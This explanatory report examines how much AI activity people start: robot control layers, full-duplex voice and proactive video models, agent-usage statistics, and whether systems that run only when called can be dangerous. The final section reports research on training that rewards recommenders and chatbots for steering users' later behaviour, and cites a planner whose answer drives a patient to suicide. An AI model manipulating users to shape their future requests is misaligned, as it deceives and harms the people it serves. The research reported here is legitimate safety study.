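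Even the number of calls depends on engineering choices that have little to do with people. *HAF-VLA* (2026), a policy for humanoid robots, predicts 100 steps of movement at a time. If a robot carried out all 100 steps at 50 a second, the model would run once every two seconds, or 1,800 times an hour. If it predicted one step at a time, it would run 180,000 times an hour, and someone watching the robot might not notice any difference.

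### Where an instruction enters a robot

Models that understand language well are generally too slow to control a robot's joints, and policies that are fast enough usually know only a few tasks. *Helix*, from the robotics company Figure, gives this as the reason for dividing the company's 2025 system in two. *Introducing Helix 02* describes its successor, which has three layers. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human intervention. The table shows roughly how often each layer would run in that time. Figure gives no rate for the top layer of Helix 02, so the first row uses the original Helix's rate.

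| Layer | What it does | Updates per second | Updates in four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets a goal | 7–9 | 1,680–2,160 |
| System 1 | Turns sensor readings and the goal into a target position for every joint | 200 | 48,000 |
| System 0 | Keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors | 1,000 | 240,000 |

A human instruction, such as "carry the bowls to the counter", enters at System 2. In the original Helix, that layer combined the words with a camera image and the position of the robot's hands, compressed the result into a list of numbers, and kept writing the latest list to shared memory. System 1 used the list currently in that memory, along with newer images of its own, and never received the words. Figure has since built Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), the company's founder, says Figure tried it in 30 rented homes without any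 new training.

Other robots have a similar structure. In *NebulaVLA* (2026), instructions go to a planner that runs about 10 times a second, above a controller that runs about 20 times a second. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a humanoid whose top layer receives the user's request, checks the results of each action, and decides whether to continue, stop or replan. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) explains that the slow upper layer takes longer to answer than the robot takes to move, so the fast lower layer keeps running without waiting while the upper one monitors it.

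The lower layers may also do something other than what the planner specified. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) found a misalignment between the planner and the executor in a robot of this kind. If such a robot breaks a bowl, the fault could lie in the instruction, the goal or the movement, and the record of what triggered each update won't help identify which.

Finishing a task doesn't stop the computation either. Helix outputs an estimate of how much of the task it has completed, which makes it easier to start the next behaviour on time. But a humanoid that has put away the last bowl must keep balancing until it is sitting, leaning or hanging from something, whereas a chatbot can be idle after its reply.

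### Voice models that listen while they speak

Older voice assistants were half-duplex, meaning they alternated between listening and speaking. A small program called a turn detector waited for the user to pause and then called the main model, whether or not the user had finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe how this caused problems at OpenAI. The detector cut the user off if it called the model too soon, and the reply felt sluggish if it called too late.

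A full-duplex model processes incoming speech while it is speaking. An early example is Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024. It divides time into 80-millisecond frames and in each one outputs either a piece of text or a padding token, which stands for the absence of a word. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) gives Moshi's delay as about 160 milliseconds in theory and 200 in practice.

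A language model can't take in and produce text at the same time. As the programmer Sean Goedecke explains, full-duplex models switch between the two in very short "micro-turns". Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, which introduced such a model in May 2026, sets these at 200 milliseconds of input followed by 200 milliseconds' worth of output. The user's device sends each piece of input as a separate request, so a ten-minute conversation contains 3,000 requests. A program sends them all on a timer, even while the user is thinking or has left the room. On one benchmark, Thinking Machines' model took its turn in 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0, both on their lowest reasoning settings.

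OpenAI moved ChatGPT's voice feature to a full-duplex model two months later. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the model can choose "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It passes harder questions to a larger model and can keep talking while it waits for the answer. The larger model still runs only when called, in this case by the voice model.

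OpenAI has also stopped measuring the service by calls. Uberti and Malkani write that engineers now ask how many conversations a processor can sustain with every frame on time, rather than how many requests it can handle. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), developers pay $0.05 a minute for the voice model. This is closer to how people pay for a telephone call than for a chatbot request.

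Other parts of ChatGPT, including the conversation display and some safety systems, still need separate messages, so a server processes the overlapping speech and divides it into turns afterwards. The text, timing and even the speaker of the newest message may change as more sound arrives. A short "mm-hmm" from the model may not become a message. A transcript in which the user speaks first and the model answers is therefore partly the server's interpretation of a conversation that had no such turns.

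### Silence as an output

If someone asks a turn-based voice assistant to count their push-ups, it may reply "Sure thing!" and then say nothing more because, as Thinking Machines points out, it is waiting for a sound but none comes. To count push-ups, a model has to keep receiving images and output either a number or nothing for each one.

*Beyond Answering* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURA 2.0, a video model that works this way. It receives video in one-second pieces. For each piece, it outputs either a silence marker or a response marker followed by words or a tool request. The server treats every piece as a separate request, so the model gets 3,600 calls an hour and answers most of them with silence.

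There are other ways for a model to decide when to stay silent. *Don't Pause* (2026) lists three that earlier video models used: a separate classifier that permits or blocks a response, a token that ends the output before it begins, and a check that compares the new scene with what the model said earlier. *STRIDE* (2026) uses a small model that watches continuously and calls a larger one when it detects a reason to speak. This design is much like that of Liu and colleagues' controller for desktop assistants.

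Models have to be trained on silence too. In AURA 2.0's training data, silence was the correct choice for about 95 to 97% of the pieces, so a model that never spoke would have been right nearly every time. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the errors on silent and spoken pieces separately and gave the two averages equal weight. With 960 silences and 40 responses, each response then counts 24 times as much as each silence. They also multiplied each error by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave the correct choice. This reduces an error to a hundredth of its weight when p is 90%, but only to a quarter when p is 50%.

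*DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a similar need in speech. Open voice models without specific training failed badly at handling a user's pauses. The paper's own model replied after about 0.3 seconds and was right about whose turn it was 94% of the time.

AURA 2.0 can also start a conversation without being asked. To train it to do this, Li and colleagues had another model examine videos and write possible opening remarks, each with a time and a reason in the scene, such as a useful warning or an interesting detail. They distinguish these openings from delayed answers. If a cook says "tell me when the water boils" and the model speaks two minutes later, it is answering a request, whereas a remark that a tea towel is too close to the flame starts a new topic. A list of calls would not show this difference, because in both cases a clock triggered the call and the user had said nothing in that second.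 Finding out whether there was a request requires reading the earlier conversation.

Li and colleagues call most earlier video models "query-driven" because the models speak only about what a user has asked for. Those models still process the video continuously rather than running only when called. The term now refers to what a model talks about instead of what activates it, which is reasonable because activation no longer distinguishes these models from one another.

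### Speaking at the right moment

A system that can speak at any moment may still choose the wrong moments. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems choose when to speak, using 1,060 interactions over 812 videos. Some of the systems had their own mechanism for making this choice. Others were ordinary models that answer one prompt at a time, so a program asked them once per second of video whether to speak.

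Each system received a timing score, which falls to zero if a response is five seconds late, and a silence score, which falls with every premature or repeated remark. Suppose an assistant says the water is boiling when it is only simmering, then says so again two seconds after the water starts to boil. The assistant scores 60 out of 100 for timing and 0 for silence.

Nearly all the systems talked too much. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 77.8 for timing and 10.9 for silence. JoyAI-VL, built for live interaction, scored 29.2 for silence but still spoke during 62 of the 69 videos in which nothing called for a response. Deleting some of a system's remarks at random didn't help, because its timing score fell about as much as its silence score rose. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the models that were queried every second, scored 44.6 overall, compared with 53.6 for human volunteers. The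 model's score doesn't account for computing time, though, and models accessed over the internet rarely answered within the one second allowed.

Voice models have nearly the opposite fault. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, wrote 40 short monologues and changed one sentence in each. The new sentence might be a question to the model, a false claim or a mention of something dangerous the speaker was about to do. The table shows, for three of the models, the share of trials in which each began to speak within four seconds.

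| What the speaker did | Moshi | PersonaPlex | MiniCPM-o 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something neutral and kept talking | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Asked the model a question and kept talking | 15% | 34% | 1% |
| Made a false claim and kept talking | 8% | 7% | 0% |
| Mentioned an imminent danger and kept talking | 10% | 16% | 0% |
| Said something neutral and paused for 1.5 seconds | 12% | 83% | 98% |

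Permission made little difference. When the speaker began by asking to be interrupted over anything unsafe, PersonaPlex spoke up after 7% of the dangers and 6% of the neutral sentences. Peng and colleagues also checked whether the models came close to speaking. For each frame of Moshi and PersonaPlex, they calculated

P(word) = 1 − P(padding) − P(end of padding)

which is the probability that the model outputs a word instead of one of its two tokens for silence. A question raised this probability in both models, but a false claim slightly lowered it. Even when the speaker stopped for ten seconds, only 14 to 15% of the replies to false claims challenged them, and only 4 to 7% of the replies to dangers included a warning.

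Moshi and PersonaPlex run at 12.5 frames a second and can start speaking in any frame without a request. In practice they mostly respond to questions and pauses, the same cues that started older assistants. Removing the turn detector let them speak unprompted, but they seldom did this well. Both models are fairly small. GPT-Live and the Thinking Machines model, which the test didn't include, may do better.

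Waiting makes such systems less useful to people who depend on them. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) is a close study of two recordings in which a blind woman looks for a stain on a blanket with her phone's camera, first with a voice agent and then with an experienced sighted helper. Only the helper acted on what the camera showed without being asked. Two recordings can't show how often agents fail in this way. Rudaz and colleagues also question whether agents should copy everything the helper did, because whoever starts an action also decides what deserves attention.

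### Stopping a machine that is moving

Choosing silence doesn't stop anything that is already happening. In AURA 2.0, a silent output doesn't interrupt a sentence that is still playing; only a new response does. Ending a task that the user no longer wants is harder still. Li and colleagues report that AURA 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored about 38% on the cancellation test in *IPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor video, while people scored 98%.

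A voice service can at least end the session from outside the model. OpenAI's safeguards act while GPT-Live is speaking and can steer the reply or close the conversation. A user who is cut off may hear only half a sentence, which is usually harmless.

Cutting power to a robot halfway through a movement may not be safe. A humanoid carrying bowls depends on a thousand corrections a second to stay upright and would fall without power. An arm without brakes would drop its load. Not calling the planner is gentler but may not stop the robot at all. In the original Helix, System 1 used the latest goal in shared memory, so it would presumably have continued towards that goal if System 2 had stopped updating it. Similarly, if a policy has already generated the next two seconds of movement, the robot may carry it out unless another part of the system intervenes.

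Engineers dealt with this long before robots had language models. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0:** the machine loses power immediately and coasts or brakes mechanically.
- **Category 1:** the controller uses the motors to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power.
- **Category 2:** the controller brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

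An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after a category 0 stop, so it may be safer for the motor to brake it first. An arm holding a tray of glasses might need category 2 for an ordinary pause, because its motors hold the tray up.

A vehicle also needs a safe place to stop. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared takes four seconds and 40 metres to stop. If its steering controller runs 50 times a second, it has to run another 200 times after someone decides to stop the car. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a system poses no unreasonable risk after a fault. An automated car might be in a safe state when stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, but not when stopped on a level crossing.

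Reaching a safe state therefore requires sensing, computing and acting when part of the system may have failed. A spoken "stop" would enter Helix at System 2, the slowest layer, which has to interpret the words. Industrial machines normally have a separate, simple circuit for the emergency stop, which works even if the planner has misunderstood the instruction or crashed.

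## How much of what AI agents do is started by people?

No AI company appears to have published the share of its agents' runs that people start. Anthropic and OpenAI have released detailed studies of their coding agents, but these mostly cover sessions in which a person was typing requests, so a person started nearly every run. OpenRouter, which passes calls to many companies' models, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, count much more activity. Programs now account for most of it, but the figures don't show how much a person asked for.

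### One log, four answers

The human-initiated share is the fraction of a system's activity that a fresh human request started. To calculate it, someone has to choose a unit. Suppose a company's assistant handles requests from staff, checks for problems every hour and responds to events such as new orders. One day's log might look like this, with invented numbers:

| What started the run | Runs | Calls per run | Total calls |
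|---|---|---|---|
| A person's request | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| An hourly check | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| An event | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| All | 84 | | 1,120 |

People started 20 of the 84 runs (24%), but those runs were longer and accounted for 600 of the 1,120 calls (54%).

The share is higher still in tokens, because re-sending the history makes long runs use disproportionately many. Suppose the first call in a run contains 5,000 tokens and each later call contains 1,000 more than the one before. A run of n calls then uses this many tokens:

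5,000n + 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2

That is 585,000 for a person's request, 95,000 for an event and 35,000 for a check, which makes the human-initiated share 72%. If each piece of text counts only once, however often the harness re-sends it, the share drops to 47%.

Runs are the natural unit for measuring who starts the work, because each trigger starts a whole run. But counting runs gives a ten-second check the same weight as a two-hour coding job. The result also depends on how often the agent runs checks. If the company switched to a check every half hour, OpenClaw's default, the share of runs started by people would fall from 24% to 19%, even if staff made the same number of requests.

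Other measures can be defined without the word "initiated". One is the number of calls per human message. If each request in the log was a single message, there were 56 calls per message, though only 30 of them came from the request itself. Another is the time since the last human input. If the last staff member left at 5 p.m., the 3 a.m. check came ten hours after the last input.

The approval rate is the share of actions that a person approves before the agent takes them, and the interruption rate is the share of runs that a person stops early. Both measure supervision, which can vary independently of who or what started the run. People may approve every action in a scheduled run, or start a run themselves and not supervise it.

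### Anthropic's coding sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public study of these measures. It draws on interactive sessions with Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 actions that Claude models requested in other companies' products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code run from beginning to end, but in the other products it can examine only one action at a time because it cannot reliably link separate calls into a session.

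The median Claude Code run lasts about 45 seconds, and that barely changed over the months studied. But the longest runs grew much longer. The length that only one run in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggests that better models were only part of the reason. Users may also have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious tasks. The length fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

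A run in an interactive session normally begins with a message from the user, so these lengths give some indication of the time since the last human input. The user typically gets a response within a minute. In the longest runs, the agent works for three quarters of an hour on one message, unless the user has to approve something along the way.

People approve fewer of Claude Code's actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt. Part of the change in approvals may come from people adjusting the settings, since Claude Code requires approval by default.

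Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. In a sample of such stops, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. These stops complicate counts of human-initiated runs. If the agent asks whether to use method A or method B and the user types "A", the reply starts a new run, and the log records a human request although the user was only answering a question. An agent that asks more questions would therefore have a higher human-initiated share in such a log.

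A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. These were again interactive sessions, so the study doesn't show how many runs start on a schedule.

### Is a person involved?

The sample of actions from other companies' products comes closer to answering the question, because those companies can choose how their products start Claude. Anthropic had Claude read the context of each action and judge whether a person was involved. Claude found signs of a person in 73% of the actions. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

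Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits. When its staff checked some of Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a program might send Claude a person's message to check for abuse. That person isn't directing Claude and may not know that Claude is reading the message. So at least a quarter of the actions probably had nobody directing them at that point, although a person may have reviewed the results later without Anthropic being able to see it.

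A person can be involved in a run without having started it. For example, a timer might start an assistant, which then waits for its owner to approve a purchase.

The sample also gives more weight to long runs, because Anthropic drew actions at random instead of runs. A run with a hundred actions is a hundred times as likely to be sampled as a run with one. In the invented log, drawing calls at random would produce a human-initiated share of about 54%, which differs from the share of runs by 30 percentage points. The error in Anthropic's data could go in either direction, depending on whether people or programs start the longer runs.

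One result concerns self-initiated work directly. Anthropic grouped similar actions and had Claude score them from 1 to 10 for autonomy, meaning independence from explicit human instructions, and for risk. A group of system checks during heartbeats like OpenClaw's scored 8.0 for autonomy, among the highest in the study, and only 1.1 for risk. Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. By contrast, retrieving medical records for a user who had asked for them scored 3.2 for autonomy but 4.4 for risk. Anthropic considers the scores more useful for comparing actions than as absolute measurements. Heartbeats were common enough to form a group in early 2026, but the published list doesn't include group sizes, so their share of the activity can't be determined from it.

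### Seventy-one hours in a day

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), OpenAI's comparable study of Codex, compared people with personal accounts, people in outside organisations and OpenAI's own staff. It counted how many agents each user had working at once during the week before 11 June 2026, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less.

Most users outside OpenAI ran one agent at a time. About 64% of personal users and 67% of organisational users never had two running at the same time that week. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran only one at a time, and 28.6% had five or more at some point.

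Johnston and colleagues also added up the hours that each user's agents worked in a day, counting parallel agents separately. The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on 11 June had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours in an average day, 88% more than in early April and the equivalent of three agents working around the clock. The totals include pauses of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, so some of this time was probably spent waiting.

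Running for a total of 71 hours in a day doesn't mean the agents started themselves. Johnston and colleagues counted only the runs that each user had initiated and left out non-interactive ones, such as those that a batch script launches, so the human-initiated share of the runs they timed is close to 100% by design. But each request now led to more work. If an employee at the 99th percentile sent 100 messages in a day, each would have led to about 43 minutes of agent work. Requests were also getting bigger. In December 2025, about 2% of sampled personal users sent Codex at least one task that a model estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, about 26% did.

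The study also shows how much a share can depend on the method of averaging. The average engineer in an outside organisation got 26.8% of their AI output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT, yet Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers' combined AI output. The figures differ because many engineers didn't use Codex at all, while those who did used it heavily. The share of agent activity started by people could vary in the same way if most users of a product never scheduled anything but a few scheduled thousands of runs.

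### Counting tokens by the look of the traffic

According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), which covers many models and applications, "agentic" API keys sent 79% of the tokens on the platform by November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. An API key is a code that identifies the customer or program making a call. Total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. On these figures, tokens from all other keys grew roughly twelvefold even as their share fell from 81% to 21%, so people could be using AI much more than before even though their share of use has shrunk.

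According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), the company labels each API key every month as agentic, human or mixed, using signals such as how often the key's calls involve tools, how many turns its conversations have, and how quickly one request follows another. In the last week of September, agentic keys used about seven times as many tokens as human ones.

Just under 90% of the tokens from agentic keys in September were parts of a prompt that the model had already processed. Only about 1% were output, compared with about 12% for human keys. Agentic keys handled seven times as many tokens in total, but models still generated more text for human keys, about 12 tokens for every seven generated for agentic keys. This is a rough calculation, and the order would reverse if the agentic figure were 2% instead of 1%, but it shows how much of the sevenfold gap comes from re-sending histories.

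The labels describe how the traffic behaves and can mislead readers about what started it. A developer who types every request into a coding agent will probably have an agentic key, because the agent uses tools and sends its calls in quick succession. The shop's nightly sales report makes one call, uses no tools and then waits a day, so by OpenRouter's signals its traffic looks rather like a person's. Tool use is a weak signal in other ways too. Johnston and colleagues found that 22% of exchanges in ChatGPT used at least one external tool, and about 40% of those in Codex used none.

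OpenRouter's figures also may not reflect AI use in general. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), a commentary on OpenRouter's August figures, notes that the platform handles only about 1% of the world's model use and serves mostly developers. OpenRouter hasn't published how it weights its signals, so nobody else can reproduce the labels. The commentary also reports that one application, Hermes Agent, used nearly as many tokens in one week as the other 49 tracked applications combined. Some tokens come from agents that repeatedly retry a failed step, which raises the agentic total without getting more work done.

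### Requests for web pages

Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page tracks requests for web pages by type of client. In June 2026, automated clients made 57.5% of these requests, overtaking people for the first time in Cloudflare's data (Fortune, 2026). Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, attributed this to the growth of agents and said he had not expected it until 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*). The French technology group Thales dates the same crossover to 2023. No company has access to the whole web, and there is no standard way to count automated traffic.

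Automated traffic includes much more than AI agents. Search engines that index pages and programs that collect prices also count, and many of these are older than language models. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises a report by the security firm Human Security, which found that traffic from AI agents and agentic browsers grew enormously in 2025 but remained a tiny share of the total.

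Some agents are probably counted as people. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven AI browsing agents, which use real browsers to do things on a person's behalf, and Cloudflare's bot detection recognised only one. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* reports that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back during one session, so labelling a whole visit as one or the other can't work perfectly. For example, someone might search for a flight, let an agent fill in the passenger details, and then take over to pay.

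Even perfect detection would show only what kind of client requested a page. If a person asks an assistant to compare ten hotels, the assistant may request 30 pages. Cloudflare would count 30 automated requests and no human ones, even though a person started the task a few seconds earlier.

Data on the tools that agents use have a similar limit. For *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 177,000 published tools and found that tools for taking action, such as running code or controlling a browser, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. These figures don't show how runs began, because an agent can use such a tool in the same way whether a person or a timer started the run.

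### What a provider would have to log

A company that runs a model can't tell from the calls alone what triggered them. Heartbeat prompts carry the same "user" label as typed messages, and a manager may type the same request, such as "summarise today's sales", that an employee saved in a schedule months ago. OpenRouter offers customers a feature that uses a second model to read each prompt and tag the call. This can identify the subject of a request fairly well, but it can't distinguish a person's request from a program's when the wording is the same.

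The missing information is usually available in the harness, because different code handles a message from a chat window, a scheduled time and an event. To make all the measures above possible, the harness would have to send the provider a few extra items with each call:

- a number for the run, which every call in that run shares
- the type of trigger: a person, a clock, an event, another program or the system's own earlier output
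- the numbers of any runs that caused this one
- the time a person wrote the instruction, and the time a person last sent any input
- a record of approvals, refusals and interruptions

Providers already count tokens to bill for them. If those records also included the run number and the trigger, providers could use them to report the human-initiated share of runs, calls and tokens. None of these items contains prompt text, so a company could report them without revealing its code or passwords.

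Some of the tools needed to measure how much agent activity people start already exist. NVIDIA has added an extension to Dynamo, its software for serving models, that lets any harness attach structured hints to a request. The hints help the server decide which calls to process first, and a field recording what triggered the request would be a small addition. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses activity logs from Claude Code and defines a turn as the sequence of interactions between one human input and the next. A company with such logs can already calculate the number of calls per message from its own developers.

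Such labels would depend on the honesty and care of the developers who build the harnesses. If a provider charged more for self-initiated runs, or restricted them, developers would have a reason to label those runs as started by people. The provider could check the labels in its own products but would mostly have to trust other developers.

Providers would also need a common rule for runs with several causes. The run in which the shop's agent ordered 200 lamps had one human cause and two automatic ones. It counts as human-initiated if one human message is enough, but as only one-third human-initiated if each cause gets equal credit.

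## Can a system that runs only when called still be dangerous?

A system that runs only when called can still be dangerous, because waiting for a question doesn't limit what its answer contains or what happens when a person acts on it. Many self-initiated systems, on the other hand, are safe because they can do too little to hurt anyone. Waiting for a call does limit how often, how fast and how unexpectedly a system acts. But it also slows the work down, so competition gives builders a reason to make systems that don't wait.

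### A harmful answer to one question

The AI planner that Karnofsky sketched in 2011 scores every possible action and reports the best one. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) objected that such a planner sounds much safer in plain English than it would be in practice. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, the charity that Karnofsky had criticised. He pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and argued that a program for much harder problems would have to use shortcuts. Its answer would then depend on which plans the shortcuts found as well as on what the user wanted.

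In one of his examples, the planner returns a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. The user asks why it would work, but nobody can check that the protein will even fold into the predicted shape, so the user must either trust the answer or not use it. Chess programs have a similar problem. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could justify a move only with a search tree of billions of possible continuations.

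Requiring the system to give answers that people can understand would not rule out harm. Yudkowsky borrowed a counterexample from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will soon die and nothing can prevent it. The patient believes this and commits suicide. The answer was easy to understand, and it got rid of the disease at no cost.

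A summary can also leave out something important. Suppose one of two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection. The summary should mention this, but it can't list every consequence of either plan. The program has to select the effects that the user would care about, and it may select badly. Users can easily reject a plan whose harm is obvious, such as the plan in *Tools versus agents* to end suffering by killing everyone, so the danger comes from plans that look fine.

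In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed building the program as a tool in his sense. People would examine its plan, ask it about the likely effects, and adjust the program until its plans looked safe before acting on one by other means. He added that he couldn't follow Google Maps' internal calculations either, but its map showed him what a route involved. Yudkowsky thought Maps was too simple to be a good guide. He said the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of inspecting it.

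Who is right depends on the question. If someone asks for the factors of 8,633 and the answer is 89 and 97, one multiplication confirms it, however the program found them. The protein is harder to check, though less so than in 2012, because software for predicting protein shapes has improved enormously. A laboratory can also make the protein and test it, but the tests could still miss a side effect that takes ten years to appear.

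The danger comes from answers whose effects people can't fully check, and running only when called doesn't make those effects easier to check. The planner would return the same DNA sequence whether a doctor or an automatic timer triggered the query.

### When answers change later questions

A query-driven system can also affect which questions people ask it next. When drivers follow directions from Google Maps, they change the traffic that the next driver asks about. The essayist Gwern Branwen uses this effect in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to argue that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, is less passive than it looks. If the app sends a thousand drivers down the same side street, they cause a traffic jam, even though each answer may have been reasonable when it appeared.

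Such effects can occur without anyone intending them, but the greater worry is that training might reward a system for causing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the mix of inputs it later receives. The change can be good, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. It is bad when a news recommender changes its readers so that their clicks are easier to predict.

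One of their tests is a game in which a system chooses each round whether to invest. If G is 1 when it invests and 0 when it doesn't, its reward in round t is

Rₜ = Gₜ₋₁ − Gₜ/2 − 1/2

Investing lowers the score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A system that always invests averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that never invests. Investing is like giving a slightly worse answer now to get easier questions later.

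Training that scored each choice only on the current round's reward almost never produced a system that invested. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that compared whole systems and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth of a group with copies of the best fifth. Systems that had invested earlier had higher scores, so the outer loop tended to copy them. Large groups often ended up investing, although each system's training still ignored future rewards.

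Even without an outer loop, scoring each choice separately doesn't always prevent a system from learning to invest. In three of five trials, a standard method called Q-learning produced a system that kept investing 80 to 90% of the time. A system that invests in this round probably invested in the last one too, so the method gives the current choice credit for a reward that the earlier choice earned.

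The researchers also tried moving each system to a different copy of the game after every round, so that another system would collect the benefit of its investment. This greatly reduced investing. But swapping didn't work well in a simulation of a news site, where readers became more interested in whatever topic they were shown and some kinds of reader left. There, the outer loop made recommenders accurate sooner and changed the readers faster. The researchers built the readers to change somewhat under any recommender, so the experiment shows only what the outer loop adds.

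Companies have used both kinds of training. According to Gwern, YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained on the later effects of its recommendations. A lead researcher said of the new system in 2019, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube's recommender mostly runs when someone opens the site or finishes a video, but its training rewarded it for what people did afterwards.

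Chatbots are a less clear case. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During training, Meta judged one reply at a time, with the earlier messages in the conversation fixed. But it selected some of the training examples partly by the predicted chance that the user would write again within ten minutes. It also compared each new version with the previous one in week-long tests on real users. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both how regularly people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how much they used them (by up to 19.4%). Meta switched training methods partly because the new one did better in such tests.

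These tests work somewhat like the outer loop in the game, with Meta's staff choosing what to keep. They don't show that the characters learned to manipulate anyone. Users may have come back because the replies were better, and the share of replies that followed instructions did rise from 59.2% to 84.8%. But a character that ended each evening's chat with "tell me tomorrow how it went" might also score well. In its activity log, every run would start with a human request, even though the character had prompted the user to make it.

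Newer training methods could make such effects easier to reward. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts a user's reaction to the next item from the user's history. Its developers used 636 million recorded events from 2.5 million users. Training a recommender on several simulated reactions in a row could reward it for changing the user's later behaviour, while scoring only the next reaction mostly would not.

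| How the system is trained | Does training reward influence on later questions? |
|---|---|
| It answers a fixed list of questions, and each answer gets its own score | No, because the answers can't change the list |
| It answers real users, and each answer gets its own score | Usually not, but a method may credit an answer with the effects of earlier ones |
| Its score covers a whole conversation or weeks of use | Yes |
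| Developers keep whichever version people use most | Yes, through the choice of version |

### Systems that act unasked and do no harm

Much software acts without a request, and few people worry about it. Yudkowsky mentions that a computer moves data around its memory without asking its owner, and that a car adjusts its fuel mixture without first suggesting the change to the driver. Such systems may act thousands of times a day, but their builders have limited each one to a narrow job, so a memory manager can normally do nothing worse than crash the computer.

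Some systems would be more dangerous if they ran only when called. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels when the car starts to skid. If the driver had to press a button to activate it and took a second and a half to do so, a car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 30 metres before the system came on.

High-frequency trading programs, another of Yudkowsky's examples, also act without asking, but they can do much more damage than a fuel controller because they can commit a firm's money. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Nobody has to approve a fuel mixture or an individual trade, so the lack of a request can't explain the difference in risk.

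### What waiting does limit

The best defence of query-driven systems is that harm also depends on how often a system acts. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is harmful and that people follow every answer. The probability of at least one harmful answer in n calls is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each call independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful call is about 1% over 10 calls and about 63% over 1,000. A system that waits for people to ask questions will usually handle fewer calls than one that a program calls all day.

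Waiting to be called also limits how far a mistake spreads before anyone notices. Suppose a shop's AI assistant starts quoting the wrong price in messages to customers, and an employee notices after five minutes. If the employee had been requesting about one message a minute, about five customers would have the wrong price, but if a program had been requesting ten a second, 3,000 would.

The third benefit is that someone expects the result. A person who has just asked for a sales summary knows roughly what it should look like and will probably read it soon. A summary that nobody requested may sit unread for days, and the shop may order stock based on it before anyone reads it.

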